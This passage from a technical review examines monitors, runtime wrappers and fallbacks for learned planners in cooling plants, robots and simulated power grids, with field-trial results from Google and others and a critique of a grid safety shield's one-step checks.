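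*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao et al., 2002) showed that damping could suppress sound routes. When one link fails and recovers, the routers around it may announce several alternative paths before they settle. A distant router can count each announcement as a new change, so a route that failed only once could stay unused for up to an hour. Well-connected networks were particularly vulnerable because they have more alternative paths. In 2006, the European network operators' forum RIPE advised against using damping with the implementations of the time.

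A 2014 internet standard, RFC 7196, recommended raising the alarm threshold from 2,000 to at least 6,000. At 6,000, changes every five minutes never cause suppression, because the score approaches only about 4,850. If changes come every three minutes, the 11th causes suppression. Damping then mainly affects routes that keep changing and does not suppress most brief recoveries.

Double counting can also occur in a plant. After a pump fails, the planner may revise its plan several times as new readings arrive, and other planners may respond to its revisions. The monitor should group the revisions that follow one disturbance, or allow time for the plans to settle, so that it doesn't count each revision as a separate sign of instability.

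### Tests on robots

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tests Sentinel, an early monitor for plan changes in learned robot policies that generate several movements at a time. The robot replans before it finishes a sequence, so successive sequences overlap. Because the sequences are partly random, Sentinel samples many of them at each replanning step and compares successive groups instead of individual plans. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs.

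In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, this method detected 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. It detected only 44% of failures in tests where the robots mostly failed by stalling or by steadily following a wrong plan. Agia and colleagues therefore added a vision-language model that assesses progress from a video of the run. Together, the two detected 93% of these failures, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points.

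They also tested the system on a real robot that pushed a chair, in 10 successful and 10 failed runs.

| Monitor | Failures detected | False alarms | Average time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes between plans | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 seconds |
| Video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 seconds |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 seconds |

These numbers are too small to establish a false-alarm rate. Agia and colleagues prove that the rate for comparable successful runs stays below a chosen limit, but with only 10 calibration runs, the lowest limit the proof supports is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

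The tests also show why a monitor should not treat unfamiliar inputs as failures. One comparison method measured how similar the robot's situation was to those in successful runs. With unfamiliar boxes, it raised an alarm in every run, although 41% of those runs succeeded.

Sentinel's sum works because each run ends. A cooling plant may run for years, and a total that only grows would eventually exceed any threshold. Its monitor would need a cumulative sum that subtracts the normal amount of change, or a score that decays.

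Later research has focused more on timing. *FailureSpot* (2026) detects when a failure begins as well as whether a run fails, but leaves using this information for recovery to future work. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) tries to predict when a language model's reasoning will start to repeat itself. Its detector adds up evidence over time, and in the loop examples the total climbed rapidly past the threshold. The paper evaluates detectors by three figures that a plant monitor also needs: the share of loops detected before the repetition starts, the share of normal texts wrongly flagged, and the average lead time.

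None of these tests covers a running cooling plant, warehouse or grid, so their detection rates may not carry over. A false-alarm rate per run is also a poor guide to continuous operation. If a plant has 96 cycles a day, a monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of cycles will raise about 29 a month. If real instability occurs once a month and the monitor detects it 90% of the time, only about 3% of its alarms will be real.

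### When an alarm is worth acting on

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested whether acting on alarms prevents any failures. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs by two robot policies, of which 262 failed. At regular points in these runs, they restored the simulator and the policy to the same state and simulated different continuations, 128,340 in total.

One policy failed in 66 runs. Only 14 of these failures were recoverable, meaning that at some point in the run the policy still had at least a roughly 50% chance of succeeding if allowed to continue. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the robot pauses, lets go if necessary and backs off, raised this number to 34. But the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures for weaker versions of the policy. Whether an alarm comes too late therefore depends on the available response.

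Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues then calculated how many false alarms an operator can afford if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. Their formula simplifies to

highest affordable false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × d × s/c,

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, s is the average saving from a correct alarm, and c is the average cost of a false one. A monitor that counted the steps since the robot last made progress had these values, with costs measured in resets:

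- 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor detected 87.9% of the failures;
- it raised these alarms at step 133 of 220 on average, which saved about 0.09 resets each;
- a false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to start again on a task it would have completed.

The monitor can then raise false alarms in at most about 1% of successful runs before it does worse than never intervening. Its actual rate was 7.25%, which added the equivalent of 0.08 resets per completed task on average compared with never intervening. Even for a detector that recognized every failure at the start, the limit would be only about 3%.

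On the two main sets of tests, no monitor clearly reduced cost compared with never intervening. With thresholds chosen to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs. Monitoring was more useful when the policy was worse. On weakened policies, one learned monitor reduced cost in three of six evaluations, with the largest reduction where 34% of runs failed.

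Standard accuracy scores did not reveal this problem, partly because every failed run lasted until the time limit, so run length alone separated failures from successes perfectly. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the step-counting monitor scored 0.98 on complete runs but only 0.64 when only an early part of each run was compared. Engineers who test a plant monitor should check for similar clues, such as a log that gets longer whenever an operator has already noticed a problem.

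The acceptable false-alarm rate depends heavily on the cost of the response. Suppose replanning becomes unstable on 5% of days, the monitor detects 80% of these days, and each correct alarm saves 10 units. If a false alarm only holds the plan for an hour at a cost of 2 units, the operator breaks even with false alarms on 21% of normal days. If it starts a fallback at a cost of 20 units, the break-even rate is 2.1%. A plant can therefore use a sensitive threshold for a mild response and a stricter one for a drastic response.

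### Responding to an alarm

The evidence behind an alarm can help to choose the response.

| Evidence | First response |
|---|---|
| Replays with the same inputs produce different plans of similar cost | Hold the current plan |
| Small errors in the estimates decide which plan wins | Widen the margin to switch |
| Promised gains repeatedly fail to appear | Hand over to the fallback |
| Sensors disagree, or no plan makes progress | Call an operator |

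Holding the plan is usually the easiest response, and the wrapper still checks every action during the hold. Howard suggests keeping the current first steps for a limited time and always breaking ties the same way. The hold ends early if the predicted risk becomes too high, a new plan has an unusually large predicted gain, or new observations show that the plans are no longer nearly equal.

The alarm can switch on and off in a cycle. With the decaying score, holding the plan for about 25 minutes ends the alarm. If the planner then resumes changing the plan every five minutes, the second change restarts the alarm, and this can happen more than 40 times a day. The monitor can avoid this by continuing to score the plans the planner proposes during the hold, so that the alarm lasts until the proposals settle. Because the held plan may become outdated, an operator should limit the length of the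 hold and choose what happens when it runs out.

Replays can show how wide the switching margin must be. If the planner's estimates vary by up to 0.8 in either direction instead of 0.5, the margin needed to prevent cycles rises from just above 1 to just above 1.6. A wider margin does not help if the planner consistently overestimates the savings from its new plans.

In that case, the fallback may be the better choice. Unstable replanning is rarely an emergency while the wrapper works, so the handover can wait for a convenient moment, as long as the equipment stays in states from which the fallback can take over. The planner can keep running without controlling the equipment, and the operator can require its proposals to stay stable for a day before giving it back control.

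An operator can resolve problems that software cannot, such as a broken sensor or a goal that no permitted plan can reach. The alarm should include the last few plans, the inputs that changed and the results of any replays, so that the operator does not have to reconstruct them. It must also show what the plant will do until someone responds, because a response at night may take longer than several decision cycles.

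## What have these safeguards done in cooling plants and power grids?

Most of the wrappers and monitors described so far ran in simulators, on robots or on aircraft. Most of the public evidence on learned planners that control working plants comes from cooling. Temperatures in cooling plants usually change slowly enough for software to check a decision every few minutes, and most of these plants have conventional rules to fall back on. The grid study described below ran entirely in simulation.

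### Google's data centers

In 2016, Google introduced a learned system that recommended cooling settings for its data centers. Operators checked the recommendations and applied them by hand, but found that this took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then let the system control the cooling directly.

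Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and the software chooses the one predicted to use the least energy among those that satisfy its safety constraints. The local control system checks the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them.

Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

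- The software estimates the uncertainty of each possible action and discards the uncertain ones.
- Every action has to pass two checks, one in the cloud and one on site.
- The cloud software and the site stay in constant communication.
- A program continuously checks for constraint violations.
- If the learned system violates a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- The switch is smooth, to prevent sudden changes.
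- Conventional rules take over whenever the plant leaves AI control.
- Operators can override the system at any time.

The on-site check still works if the cloud software has a bug, but neither check can enforce a limit missing from both lists. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it might eventually use, accepting smaller savings in return for safety.

Google reported that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. Changes in equipment, weather or computing load could explain part of the improvement, because the comparison is with past performance. Google described the design of the safeguards but gave no figures for constraint violations, automatic switches or operator overrides, which would show how often the safeguards acted.

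A better-known figure, a 40% cut in cooling energy, comes from the 2016 recommendation system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticized this claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

### What is known since 2018

Public sources contain little about how the system has operated since. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because that would require a public primary source ruling out predictive control. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or its AI company DeepMind, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's. The wrapper has to check a trained model's choices whichever method Google used.

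Google's *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, a podcast episode recorded in 2025, lists AI for cooling plants among its topics. This suggests continued interest but doesn't show how many sites use the system. Google's efficiency page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, gives a fleet-wide power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025 and does not mention learned cooling control. A ratio of 1.09 means that data centers use 9% more energy than their computing equipment alone. Even if all of this overhead were cooling and learned control had cut it by 30% everywhere, the ratio without learned control would be about 1.13. Newer buildings could account for a difference that small.

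Pellerzi, who works on building Google's data centers, also gives a good reason to test fallbacks on real equipment. His team once refueled a site's backup generators as if in an emergency and found that their plan had left out the time to unload the fuel. A truck carries about 7,200 gallons and can pump at most 300 gallons a minute, so unloading takes at least 24 minutes, plus the time to get through the gate and connect the hoses. A cooling plant's old controller needs similar tests once it is only a rarely used fallback, because an unmeasured delay could make the wrapper hand over too late.

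### Two commercial cooling plants

Luo and colleagues tested their software at two cooling plants, one serving several university buildings and the other a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At one of the plants, it controlled 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. The software made a decision every five minutes and had to finish within one minute of receiving fresh readings.

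It had to respect 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations, meaning future sensor readings. Each decision had four steps:

1. The software generated candidate combinations of settings and removed those that broke an action constraint. It kept at most 100,000.
2. Ten neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each constrained sensor reading.
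3. The software removed candidates predicted to break an observation constraint, with a margin for disagreement among the networks.
4. It usually chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions it explored instead, favoring promising candidates on which the networks disagreed.

This method filters candidates as described earlier, using an exact test for the actions and a learned test for the observations. The software can guarantee a limit on its own setpoints, such as 42°F for a chiller, but it can't guarantee that a temperature sensor will stay at or below 45°F over the coming minutes, because that also depends on the weather, the building's cooling load and the lasting effects of earlier actions. The facility managers tolerated small violations of the observation constraints, so these were not hard constraints.

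The margin in step 3 was one standard deviation of the networks' predictions. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the networks predict a peak of 44.2°F on average. If the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the software compares 44.7°F with the limit and accepts the candidate. If the standard deviation is 1.0°F, it compares 45.2°F with the limit and rejects the candidate.

This margin is modest, because even if the errors were normally distributed with exactly this standard deviation, a candidate that barely passed would still break the limit 16% of the time. Searching up to 100,000 candidates also gives the software many chances to find one whose violation the networks miss. And if all ten networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree and the margin disappears.

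In early versions of the model, the networks' predictions often did not depend on the proposed action. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict from the plant's state alone. If a model predicts the same temperature for every candidate action, the filter can only accept all of them or reject all of them. Ordinary accuracy scores did not reveal the problem, because the predictions fitted the old data well.

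Luo and colleagues therefore tested whether the model had learned a few dozen known relationships, such as how energy use changes when a chiller's setpoint moves by 0.5°F. They decided whether to deploy a new model mainly on the combined result of these tests. They also gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from the learned planner's own operation, even though they had about ten times as much data from the old controller.

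### How the plants limited chiller switching

To prevent frequent switching, chillers could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Before stopping one, the planner would have to predict whether the others could meet demand for the next two hours, or 24 decision cycles, but the networks predicted only three cycles ahead.

Luo and colleagues handled this by using a set of rules, based on expert knowledge and past data, to choose how many chillers to run. The model chose the remaining settings. They also excluded the chillers' starting order from the experiment because it could change only every few weeks.

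The two-hour limit works like a commit window. Conventional rules made the switching decisions in the trials, so the results show that a learned planner can work alongside such a limit but don't show whether it can plan under one.

The other settings had weaker protection against frequent changes. The software generated more candidates near the previous settings than far from them, so small changes were more likely. But it did not penalize changes, so a setpoint could still move back and forth. Exploration added more changes: at 288 decisions a day, a 5% exploration rate means about 14 exploratory decisions, which a monitor could misclassify as churn unless they were labeled in the log.

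### Conflicting rules and broken limits

The facility managers had never had to write their constraints as formal inequalities, and some of the first versions conflicted. In several decision cycles, filtering removed every candidate. The wrapper was designed to return control to the plant's old controller in such cases. Luo and colleagues then traced the conflicts and corrected the constraints with Trane Technologies, which provided the building management system.

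Other constraints left some actions available but were still too strict. The team found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions and noticing that the old controller sometimes took actions forbidden to the planner. They relaxed the planner's constraints in these cases.

The planner met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. At times the limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. A violation count alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the planner made a bad decision or the plant could not meet the limit. Comparing both controllers in similar weather and under similar load helps to distinguish the two cases.

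Control also returned to the old controller if the planner broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if either company was uncomfortable with the planner's recommendations. After a manual shutdown, Trane had to flip a switch before the planner could resume. This prevents rapid alternation between the two controllers, but the plant has to wait for a person to re-enable the planner.

One of the planner's successes also shows that its safety checks depend on accurate sensors. A chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The planner learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the reading on the main pipe to exactly 45°F. That setting was correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if that sensor read 2°F too low, the water was 2°F too warm and the planner still passed every check.

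### What the trials measured

For three months at each site, the planner and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues grouped the hourly results by outside temperature and cooling load, then compared the controllers within each group. Energy use was about 9% lower with the planner at one site and 13% lower at the other. Trane had tuned the old controllers beforehand, so the savings might be larger at an ordinary plant.

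This is stronger evidence than Google's comparison with its own past, because both controllers ran in the same season on the same equipment, but it covers only part of the year. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high loads, when the equipment has less spare capacity and the constraints are probably hardest to meet.

Alternating controllers daily also gave each site about 45 handovers in each direction, which is useful practice for a fallback. But the analysis excluded the first two hours after each handover, about 8% of the data, to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. A rough transfer would be most visible in those hours. The team also did not test the system with individual safeguards removed, so the results do not show how much each one contributed.

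### Other field trials

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooling controller on historical records and ran it in a working data center. They report energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operational constraints in 2,000 hours of experiments. This is a good record, but it covers only 83 days. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, a rate of one every 28 days would still be compatible with this record at 95% confidence.

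*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes an older trial in which a controller learned a simpler, linear model of a server floor by making cautious random changes, then used the model to plan fan speeds and water flow. The paper reports that the controller cooled a large commercial system safely and cost-efficiently.

None of these field results comes from an independent evaluator. Google reported on its own data centers, Luo's co-authors came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, and some of Zhan's co-authors worked for Global Data Solutions, though their paper appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be of little use for predicting what another operator would save.

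Performance can also decline after a successful trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, reports that performance degraded in field studies as conditions changed, and concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments.

### A shield for power grids

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained a planner to change the connections in a simulated grid. Malik measured safety mainly by line loading, which is a power line's load divided by its thermal limit, so a value above 1 means an overload.

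According to the paper's appendix, the shield simulates one step ahead before each action. If any line's predicted loading exceeds 0.98, the shield blocks the action and does nothing instead. The main text gives a typical limit of 1.0 and describes a search for a similar safe action. It also includes reconnecting lines and adjusting generators among the planner's options, while the appendix lists only disconnecting one line or doing nothing.

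Malik trained the planner on a small grid called Case14, then tested it on that grid and, without retraining, on others. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. Some versions used a hierarchical planner, which chooses from a short list of preset operations. The table gives averages for a test with forced line outages and a test on a large grid.

| Test | Version | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
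|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage, small grid | Ordinary planner | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Outage, small grid | Ordinary planner with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Outage, small grid | Hierarchical planner with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Ordinary planner | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical planner | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical planner with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

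With the shield, the ordinary planner survived 158 steps after an outage, up from 50 without it. The shield blocked an action in about 15% of steps, yet the average peak loading was still 1.14. This contradicts the paper's claim that the shield enforces the limits regardless of how good the planner is.

The hierarchical planner survived every outage run, but the shield intervened only about once every four runs, so most of the improvement probably came from the planner. A comparison with the same planner without the shield would have settled this, but the outage test did not include one. On another unfamiliar grid, the shielded hierarchical planner survived 190 steps on average, with a peak loading of 0.84 and 0.1 vetoes per run.

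The large-grid test provides little evidence on whether the shield improves survival, because every version lasted all 200 steps, including the ordinary planner without a shield. The shield lowered the hierarchical planner's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the ordinary planner's peak was 0.88 without one. The "shield only" result is hard to interpret because the paper describes this version both as the ordinary planner with a shield and as random actions with a shield.

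### What a one-step check misses

Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 100, share a load of 180, so each has a loading of 0.60. The planner proposes disconnecting one, and the shield accepts because it predicts a loading of 0.90 on the other two. If demand then rises to 220, the loading on those two reaches 1.10, compared with 0.73 if all three were still connected.

If the planner can only disconnect lines, it cannot undo a bad disconnection. The shield would block it from disconnecting another line, but would substitute no action, which leaves the overload in place. This could explain how the average peak reached 1.14 despite a limit of 0.98. The outages alone probably don't explain it, because the hierarchical planner's average peak was 0.85 in the same kind of test.

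A vetoed action can also be better than its substitute. If a line's loading is 1.10 and the proposed action would lower it to 1.02, the shield still vetoes the action because 1.02 is above the limit. The shield should compare the proposal with doing nothing and choose whichever leaves the smaller overload.

To catch the first mistake, the shield would have to check whether the remaining lines could carry the highest demand expected over several steps and withstand the loss of another line. It would also need a terminal safe set to have the recursive feasibility of a predictive safety filter. Malik acknowledges that one-step checks may miss delayed overloads, and that a real grid would need a fast, reliable model in place of the simulator.

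### Systems that have not reached the plant

Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025), in *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, designed a planner for four chillers that cool nine buildings at an Australian university. It plans 24 hours ahead and carries out only the first step. They estimate that it would use 66 MWh over a two-month evaluation period, compared with 92 MWh under the existing rules, a saving of 28%. They report no live deployment.

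Some constraints described as hard were enforced through penalties during training. The planner broke the chillers' minimum load more often than the existing rules did, mostly when demand was below 300 kW. The three large chillers have a capacity of 1,700 kW each and a minimum load of 20%, or 340 kW, so none could serve such a low demand within the limit. The smaller fourth chiller could go down to 142 kW, so a wrapper could have kept to the minimum load at demands between 142 and 300 kW by choosing that chiller, as long as its other limits allowed it. The 2026 review of data-center energy use supports this approach, citing a study in which correcting unsafe actions reduced temperature violations far more than reward penalties did.

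Learned scheduling in factories has also rarely been validated in real plants, according to reviews cited by Kröger, Buschermöhle and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario*. Their test is a simulation based on an industrial coating line. One learned scheduler had the smallest average deviation from due dates but left 145 products unfinished, compared with 54 for another. Kröger and colleagues note that the conventional rules they compared ran without human supervision, whereas in a real factory people would step in when a machine failed.

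Two other data-center projects focus on testing before deployment. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes evaluating a learned controller's decisions in a digital twin, a simulation kept synchronized with the real plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out four steps toward deployment: developing safety rules in simulation, testing the controller on a small physical system, running it in shadow mode at a real data center, and finally giving it control of a non-critical part. In shadow mode, the controller receives live readings, but the software only logs its decisions and compares them with the existing controller's.

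### Did anyone measure replanning stability?

Google's account and the studies by Luo, Malik, Musgrave, Kröger and their colleagues do not measure how often plans changed without good reason. They do not report the share of steps edited, the number of reversals, or the expected and actual gains from revisions.

Some studies came close to measuring how often a planner revised its plan. Luo and colleagues limited chiller switching, and Musgrave and colleagues penalized frequent switching in training, but neither group reported how often switching occurred. Malik counted vetoes, which measure disagreement between the planner and the shield. Kröger and colleagues measured the time lost to color changes, which reflects the schedule the line carried out but not how often the scheduler revised it beforehand.

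The trials at the two commercial sites would have suited such a measurement because the controllers alternated daily. Engineers could have counted how often each setpoint reversed direction within an hour under each controller, comparing only hours with similar weather and load. They would have had to exclude the exploratory decisions and the changes ordered by the chiller rules. Shadow mode could partly answer the question without risk to the plant, since it records how often the planner's proposals change. But the plant does not respond to those proposals, so shadow mode cannot show whether the planner would cause oscillations once in control.
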